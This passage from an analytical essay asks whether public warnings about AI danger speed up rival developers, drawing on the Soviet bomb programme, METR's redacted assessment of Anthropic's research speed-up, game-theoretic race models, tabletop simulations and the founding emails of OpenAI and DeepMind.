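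Bostrom describes the same inference in general terms: an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Flerov already knew the idea, but he learned from the journals that foreigners took it seriously enough to hide it. In 1940 he, Kurchatov and two colleagues had submitted a plan to the Soviet Academy of Sciences for research on using the energy of a fission chain reaction. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) had called for work on the military uses of atomic energy four months before Germany invaded.

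The Soviet leadership needed more persuading than the physicists did, but it had a better source in its spies. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that the earlier assumption was that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future. Soon after the German invasion in June 1941, Soviet spies reported large British and American efforts to develop one. By 1943 intelligence had confirmed Flerov's suspicion, and the authorities recalled him from the front that year. Kurchatov led the Soviet project, which tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

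Unlike al-Qaeda, the Soviet Union had the scientists and resources to succeed, but it would very probably have pursued the bomb even if Flerov had never read those journals. His letter shows that a well-informed rival can draw conclusions from silence, but it is much weaker evidence that silence caused the Soviet programme.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Al-Qaeda wanted to kill people, so a warning about mass death described what it was looking for. Few companies or governments want to lose control of their own AI systems. A warning about AI attracts them only if it also implies that the technology will be powerful or profitable. A prediction of machines far cleverer than people implies this.

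Such a warning could more plausibly have alerted someone in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Few politicians or investors then took the prospect of superintelligent machines seriously, and a wealthy reader could have first learned of them as a danger and then decided to fund their development. The best-known possible example is the founding of OpenAI in 2015. AI researchers, however, already knew that their field might succeed, and large technology companies already had commercial reasons to invest in it.

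After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection could see what AI could do. It became hard to name a serious rival that had overlooked the technology or would have kept overlooking it for long.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before ChatGPT there was a 60% chance that a particular rival had overlooked advanced AI, a 30% chance that a warning would then catch its interest, and a 50% chance that it could act on that interest. If it would otherwise have taken another four years to notice, the warning brought its programme forward on average by

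0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.36 years,

or about four months. Now reduce the chance that the rival had overlooked AI to 5% and the delay to six months, and leave the rest alone. The result is less than two days.

The calculation covers only whether a rival notices AI at all. A company that has been building models for years may still not know which of a hundred possible improvements to assign its best engineers to. A competitor's account of what is speeding up its own research could shorten that search, as Bostrom feared.

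### METR's assessment of Anthropic

This problem arose in November 2026. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, had been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

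METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

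Readers could not check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement in methods rather than hardware), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

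The headline figure is very unlikely to have alerted a competitor, because Anthropic had already published its coding statistics in June. Thomas Kwa of METR had used that text as a starting point for modelling the speed-up in research, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Details of bottlenecks could be more useful to competitors, who know roughly which parts of their research they might automate but perhaps not where the remaining delays are or how much they would gain by removing them. Other frontier labs could use that information at once, though they may already have discovered it in their own work. Outsiders cannot tell whether they have, because Anthropic removed the evidence that would settle the question.

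A competitor learns from the redaction notice that Anthropic believes it has found something worth hiding, much as Flerov learned from the gap in the journals. This probably helps the competitor little, because frontier labs hide most of their methods anyway. A suspicious competitor could instead take the secrecy for a boast, as critics did when OpenAI withheld its GPT-2 language model in 2019.

### Whether to publish the evidence

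Anthropic defended the redactions in a letter of 4 December to Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, who had asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote for the company that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White declined to provide it, admitted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called the decision a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

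The safety argument for withholding the information is serious. If the danger is that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can supervise, then helping more companies build such systems increases it, and nobody can take back what has been published. But withholding also protects Anthropic's lead, and a company that cared only about profit would have made the same redactions.

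Secrecy may also delay rivals for less time than its defenders hope. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Hatz reports that Ord, who studied that failure, expects key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate even if security is as tight as it was at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb. She also reviews Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can damage deliberation within organisations and the trust that cooperation requires.

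Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made the case for publishing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that AI companies need to know their competitors' safety practices in enough detail to try them. Because sharing such details privately is socially and legally difficult, companies learn about each other mainly from public documents. Publication would also let outside scientists form their own views and judge whether evaluators had done a good job. Cotra accepted that some redaction to protect intellectual property was unavoidable. Her observation that researchers study rival companies' risk reports also supports Anthropic's worry, since the same researchers would study a report on how to go faster.

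The public missed information relevant to safety. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and included the caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

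Redaction also makes the warning less useful to a rival deciding whether to slow down. The rival has to trust METR's judgement, although METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access. Bot Mutiny notes that midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Knowing that division would have been especially useful to a competitor judging the company's sincerity, because computing power used for safety is not available for building a better product.

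Byrne (2026) replied the day he received the letter. He accepted that Anthropic might have grounds not to publish sensitive material, but said its reasoning reinforced concerns that frontier companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would give competitors nothing unless it leaked, and would let the committee judge whether the redactions protect what Anthropic says they protect. It would not meet Cotra's objection, because outside scientists and rival labs would still have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

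## When a believed warning slows a rival and when it speeds one up

A rival can believe a warning completely and still speed up. Its decision also depends on what it expects its competitors to do and how much its own restraint would reduce the danger. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the American government to delay the atomic bomb until scientists had done more calculations and tests. The bomb's designers showed that this was improbable, though Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the decision to continue partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress.

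### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut those countries off from their colonies. Two AI developers may be in a similar position if each builds stronger systems solely to avoid being at the other's mercy.

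Jervis compared the Stag Hunt with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter likes sharing the stag best, so he will stay at his post if he trusts the others to stay at theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect, even though both would have been better off cooperating.

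A Stag Hunt can fail through fear alone, because a hunter may leave if he suspects that someone else is about to. Jervis observed that voicing this suspicion makes failure more likely. The other hunters then expect him to leave, so they are more likely to leave themselves, which gives him more reason to go first. A warning that AI is dangerous and that competitors cannot be trusted to stop could have the same effect.

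The fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. Officials can also overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building one after comparing what would happen if Britain built, if Russia did and if both did, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

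### A race in numbers

An invented example shows when a warning changes a rival's choice. Here the rival believes everything the sender says about the danger, whereas the earlier Bayesian example was about whether to believe the sender.

Suppose a disaster costs everyone 1,000 (*D*). Whoever builds the technology first gains a prize of 100 (*V*), and losing to someone else costs 100 (*S*). If both sides build, the rival wins with probability 0.4 (*w*). The chance of disaster is *p*₀ with one builder and *p*₁ with two. While the sender keeps building, a rival that holds back can expect

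−*p*₀*D* − (1 − *p*₀)*S*

and a rival that races can expect

−*p*₁*D* + (1 − *p*₁)(*wV* − (1 − *w*)*S*).

Before the warning, the rival puts the risk of disaster at 5% with one builder and 6% with two. Holding back is worth −145 and racing −78.8. The warning convinces it that the figures are 10% and 12%, which makes holding back worth −190 and racing −137.6. The rival now thinks its prospects are much worse, but it still races because holding back would remove only two percentage points of risk and would leave it certain to lose if no disaster occurred.

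If the sender stops, a rival that also holds back gets 0, because nobody builds. A rival that builds alone can expect −*p*₀*D* + (1 − *p*₀)*V*, which is +45 at a risk of 5% and −10 at 10%. A warning that raises the rival's estimate of the risk from 5% to 10% therefore gives it a reason to hold back. But if the warning also convinces the rival that the prize is worth 200, building alone is worth +80 even at a 10% risk.

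| The rival's expected payoff | Only sender builds | Both build | Only rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning (5% and 6%) | −145 | −78.8 | +45 | 0 |
| After the warning (10% and 12%) | −190 | −137.6 | −10 | 0 |
| After the warning, with the prize doubled | −190 | −102.4 | +80 | 0 |

The warning has turned a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the rival wants to build whatever the sender does, into a Stag Hunt, in which the rival wants to do the same as the sender. Doubling the prize turns the game back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic's June 2026 text could have given rivals reasons both to slow down and to speed up, since it combined a concern about losing control with figures on how much faster the company's engineers were working.

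While the sender keeps building, the rival cares less about the total risk than about how much its own work would add. If one builder creates a risk of 10%, the rival would hold back only if joining in raised the risk to more than 17%. A firm that trails the leaders may think it adds almost no risk, so it can agree that AI is dangerous and still see no reason to stop.

The rival's choice also depends on how much harm it thinks a disaster would do. At risks of 10% and 12%, it would hold back even while the sender kept building if it put that harm above 3,620. A government thinking of human extinction might choose a far higher number, while one imagining a bad industrial accident might think 1,000 too high.

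The example treats the race as a single all-or-nothing decision for each of two players. A real rival could slow down without stopping, or wait to see what the sender did. It would have to check that the sender had stopped. If a third developer carried on, the risk would not fall to zero. A company might also ignore harm to anyone but itself. In the example, the risk depends only on the number of builders, but real developers can also affect it by choosing how careful to be.

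### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winning team's project succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

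In the model, a team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams do not care who wins, and when it is 1, a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. All the teams already know that cutting corners raises the chance of disaster, which is what a warner hopes to convince them of.

They cut corners anyway, and how much depends on what they know about each other. If *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the runner-up would gain nothing by taking more risks to overtake. A leader with a small lead therefore takes few precautions.

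For two teams and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

Knowing more about capabilities generally makes this race more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team can win only if the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, the race is dangerous whenever the two teams are close. But making capabilities public can also lower the risk. With μ and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

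Halving the enmity cuts the risk by almost half in this example. To show what high enmity might look like in an AI race, Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Adding teams raises the risk in most cases. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that a more fragmented industry devotes more of a fixed pool of resources to speed.

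### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck in a race between two states. If a state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

*e*^(*mkᵢ*) / (*e*^(*mkᵢ*) + *e*^(*mkⱼ*)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 10.

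More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety adds more to a state's chance of winning. When capabilities are made public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners to win. On balance, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the example the paper plots, private information becomes safer once decisiveness (*m*) passes about 6. The danger also grows if the eventual loser's tests can cause a disaster, since each side then has less to gain from its own caution.

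These results suggest that the forecast in a warning may matter as much as the danger the warning describes. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state to see a race as more decisive when it expects fast progress or is sure of the key technical facts. A developer that says AI will soon build its own successors, mainly by scaling up known methods, may therefore persuade a rival that a small lead is worth a large risk. The researchers caution that accepting unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase risk needlessly. They leave for later research the possibility that a state may cut corners merely because it thinks its rival sees the race as decisive.

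Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War races. In October 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up a race it thought it had lost. But the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States sped up its missile production. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this build-up by credibly sharing its real capabilities.

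Sputnik, the first satellite, was launched in the same month and gave the United States better evidence. It showed what the Soviet Union could do and how small the gap was, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, assembled six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build more.

The paper uses one historical case for each combination of gap size (large or small) and information (public or private), so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The United States had other reasons to want missiles and kept building them after learning in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, so the boast may have sped up a buildup that would have happened anyway.

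### When rivals can respond

In both of these models, each side chooses its level of safety once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. They begin with Amodei's September call to slow development and ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

In the model, a safety threshold represents progress in safety research and in institutions' readiness, and it rises at a constant rate. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk grows as the leader moves further above the threshold. The leader can pause until safety or its competitor catches up, and either firm can restart at any time.

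When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm would want to leave on its own. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader pauses at some point. At risk levels in between, both are equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A believed warning that raised both firms' estimates of the risk could therefore make restraint possible without ensuring it.

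Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can conceal its newest systems until release can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that knowledge of competitors' capabilities adds to the danger. The findings differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they learn, so openness helps them detect cheating as well as measure how close the race is. Publishing capabilities is therefore more useful alongside an agreement to slow down than in a race where nobody intends to slow down.

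Investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner, according to Hatz's summary of a model by Stafford and colleagues. Their paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also finds that a state that is behind will not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable, or if the two sides are only moderately hostile. A warning might persuade a weak competitor to wait, but not a strong and hostile one.

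### What happened in 43 simulated races

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which participants play governments and AI companies trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It draws on a structured review in which an independent specialist questioned the three senior facilitators.

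A race generally developed between the technology companies, whose players emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Companies usually sided with their own country's government. Races often ended when the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system, though teams also often reached the goal at the same time. Stealing the trained models or the secrets behind them was among the most common moves. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required coordination. The facilitators became more worried that a race could lead to war.

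The players had heard a lot about the danger, since one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. They still raced, which fits the models, but the game's designers had set up conditions resembling a race. Players also had nothing real at stake and could not know how a real president or chief executive would behave. The findings are the impressions of people who ran the game and helped write the paper. They did not compare games with and without a public warning, so the exercise cannot show what a warning changes. The game is more useful for revealing moves that planners might otherwise overlook, such as a company reassuring its government while cutting back on safety.

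### Does talk of a race create one?

Speakers often combine warnings about AI danger with race talk, meaning claims that countries or companies are competing to reach advanced AI first. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the risk of misaligned AI was one reason for the United States to compete fiercely, because a healthy lead would give it time to spend on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that for this to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then want to use its lead for safety.

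Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race carries its own risks. In *The most dangerous fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh later concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. They add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story becomes widely believed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, argues that when a country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

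The argument that talk of a race can start one is strongest if the situation is a Stag Hunt, where each side will hold back only if it expects the other to. Talk of a race can destroy that expectation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides would race even if nobody mentioned it, though such talk could still do harm by making the prize look larger or defeat look worse. So talk of a race is most likely to start one when the speaker's rivals already fear the technology enough to prefer a joint halt.

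The evidence that race talk has changed Chinese decisions is thin. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, reports a remark made at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025. The American government had just published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The remark shows that the participant had heard the declaration and thought it damaging, but not that any policy changed because of it.

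Transformer has much better evidence of how American companies used the story. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up with an "AGI Manhattan Project" that he said China had started. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors.

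Later campaigns made similar claims. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and invoked it in every policy proposal. Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Amodei cited the danger of China building powerful AI first when he called for tighter export controls, while the chip maker Nvidia said America would win by sharing its technology with the world.

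This record shows that race talk was useful, but not how often it changed a decision. The Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, while the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI were pressing for more. American officials also had China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 to consider. Sometimes race talk came after the decision. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right.

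Defenders of race talk can reply that the competition is real. The United States restricts China's access to chips, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American technology controls and China's responses, and predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. Those controls put pressure on China whether or not anyone talks about a race.

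However, China and the United States could be competing hard for markets and military advantage without either having committed itself to reaching superintelligence first. Hatz found that scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd if it were in a race.

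Real competition does not oblige anyone to abandon safety standards either. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and safety organisations of using an alleged arms race and speculative "existential" risks to justify lower standards for military AI. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. During the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. His example shows that a country can set explicit safety limits while competing with a dangerous rival. However, his limit was for power stations, and the comparison is weaker for systems that governments see as decisive weapons.

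## Did warnings about AI create the AI labs?

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yudkowsky had spent about two decades warning that AI much smarter than people would probably kill them. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

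Yudkowsky had already given a much darker account on the same site. He wrote that OpenAI's launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival by destroying an emerging spirit of cooperation and starting a contest over who would build the technology. In both accounts, people who feared AI ended up speeding up its development. Gregory's *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* makes the same claim more generally about the people most worried about safety.

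Founders who talk about danger may believe that AI could escape human control, or they may distrust whoever is ahead in the race to build it. Even someone who expected AGI to be perfectly obedient would have reason to worry about whom it obeyed. The founders of the five labs most often mentioned in this argument differed in how much of each motive they had.

| Lab | Founded | Main founders | Whom they were reacting against |
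|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Google and DeepMind |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | OpenAI |
| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk | OpenAI and Google |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Labs under commercial pressure |

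### DeepMind

DeepMind's founders knew the warnings well. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced him and Hassabis to Peter Thiel, an investor who was also funding Yudkowsky's research institute, and Thiel's firm invested early. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and later a major donor to AI safety, also invested. So did Musk, who said in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on the technology and was not looking for a return.

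This supports part of Altman's remark, but DeepMind benefited from an introduction within a small circle of people, some of whom feared superintelligence and some of whom were excited by it. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI when they met Thiel. Hassabis was more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). The decision that may have depended on the warnings was therefore the investment. Few investors in 2010 would have funded a company that had no product and aimed to build general intelligence, so without this circle DeepMind might have started later or smaller.

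DeepMind probably would not have stayed small for long. Google bought it in 2014, reportedly for between $400 million and $650 million, according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. By then Google had commercial reasons to want the best AI researchers.

### The emails that founded OpenAI

The evidence on OpenAI is much better, because Musk sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its original purpose as a charity, and the case made many private messages public. Musk and Altman had both heard the warnings. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers in August 2014. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended the same book.

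Three months later, on 25 May, Altman sent Musk the message that began the project, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn startup-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

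A warning could explain only part of this reasoning. It might have made Altman wish that somebody could stop AI, but his belief that nobody could had to come from elsewhere, as did his preference for a builder other than Google. He gave Musk no reason for distrusting Google and evidently did not think he needed one. Once he took the danger as given, he had to consider only how much his own project would add to it, as the rival does in the race example.

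In June Altman sent a fuller plan, which also appears in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The lab would try to create the first general AI, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". He also proposed delaying a public letter on regulation until the lab was under way, when he could release it with a message about the constraints the world needed. Musk agreed to everything, so the two men were planning to start a new competitor and then issue a public warning.

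TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a November 2015 email that is the clearest statement of Musk's motives before the launch. Musk wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence, then "action should follow belief", even if that left less time for Tesla and SpaceX. In the same exchange he proposed calling the lab Freemind, to contrast it with what he considered DeepMind's plan to rule everyone. He was writing privately about how to spend his own time, so we have little reason to think he was inventing the fear. But he gave both fear of AI and opposition to DeepMind as motives, and did not say which mattered more.

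The founders also designed the lab to be both cautious and ahead of its rivals. Altman suggested a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the release of anything dangerous, and a rule that the directors must approve any technology that might endanger humanity. A firm that wanted only to beat Google would hardly have needed either. Yet Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On its website, OpenAI combined the two aims by saying that the world would need "a leading research institution" able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest (Fortune, 2017).

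### How distrust of DeepMind took over

After the launch, the emails are mostly about competition. In February 2016 Musk thought that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. A few days later, Brockman asked how much OpenAI should pay to recruit researchers. Musk told him to offer more because OpenAI would otherwise "get whipped by Deepmind", and said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The exchange is unusually clear evidence of a decision changing, and Musk's stated reasons were DeepMind's progress and its supposed wish to dominate.

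Hassabis troubled Musk personally. According to Digitpatrox, Brockman testified that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, told him that a good future was very unlikely unless somebody slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted he could do so in any meaningful way. He had just told his co-founders that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without dramatic change, and he left the OpenAI board that month. In November 2018 he wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and would try to build one through Tesla.

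Brockman still feared catastrophe in January 2018, when he wrote in an email about fundraising and hiring that it would not matter who won if everyone died. He wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, reversing the Cold War slogan, and to refuse to risk destroying the world in a close race. In the same email, he proposed growing from about 100 staff at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later.

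The co-founders' distrust soon extended to each other. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Musk wanted initial control. Sutskever and Brockman replied that OpenAI existed to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Altman testified in 2026 that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports.

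The founders believed both that AI might escape everyone's control and that it would give its owner enormous power. The second belief explains far more of what they quarrelled about, because it gave them reason to fear any owner. If the danger is that AI escapes control, who owns it matters only because some owners may be more careful than others.

It also helps explain how someone could warn the public about AI while building it. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk a plan to have the best AI results every year, increase OpenAI's stock of graphics processors from 600 to 5,000 and secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Musk did not mention this plan when, as Gregory notes, he urged a meeting of American governors less than a week later to regulate AI before it was too late.

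### A warning that Google's founder dismissed

At the 2026 OpenAI trial, Musk testified that OpenAI existed because of a conversation he had with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and his answer was an open-source non-profit, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

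Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk also said he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* adds that he focused more intently on the issue after his meetings with Obama and Google failed to address the risks. If this is right, Musk began building AI because his warnings had failed and he concluded that he could not leave the technology to the people he had warned.

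Musk was testifying more than ten years later, in a lawsuit that required him to show that he had given money for a charitable purpose. Page probably did use the insult, since in a 2017 book the physicist Max Tegmark described hearing him use the word against Musk. But the first proposal in the released emails came from Altman, and it does not mention Page. The quarrel may explain why Musk was ready to pay for such a project, but not why Altman suggested it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk himself gave the jurors two reasons for the non-profit: concern about safety and a wish to keep companies like Google from having sole control.

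On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and it made no finding on whether the company had betrayed its mission, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The messages from 2015 to 2018 therefore remain the best evidence of what the founders wanted.

### Hassabis warns OpenAI

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Hassabis emailed Musk to warn him about its plans. An early release of the correspondence concealed the sender's name, but the trial exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows it. Hassabis had seen OpenAI's founders praising open-source AI in interviews. He told Musk that publishing everything would not magically solve the safety problem, that there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous", and that it might increase the risk to the world.

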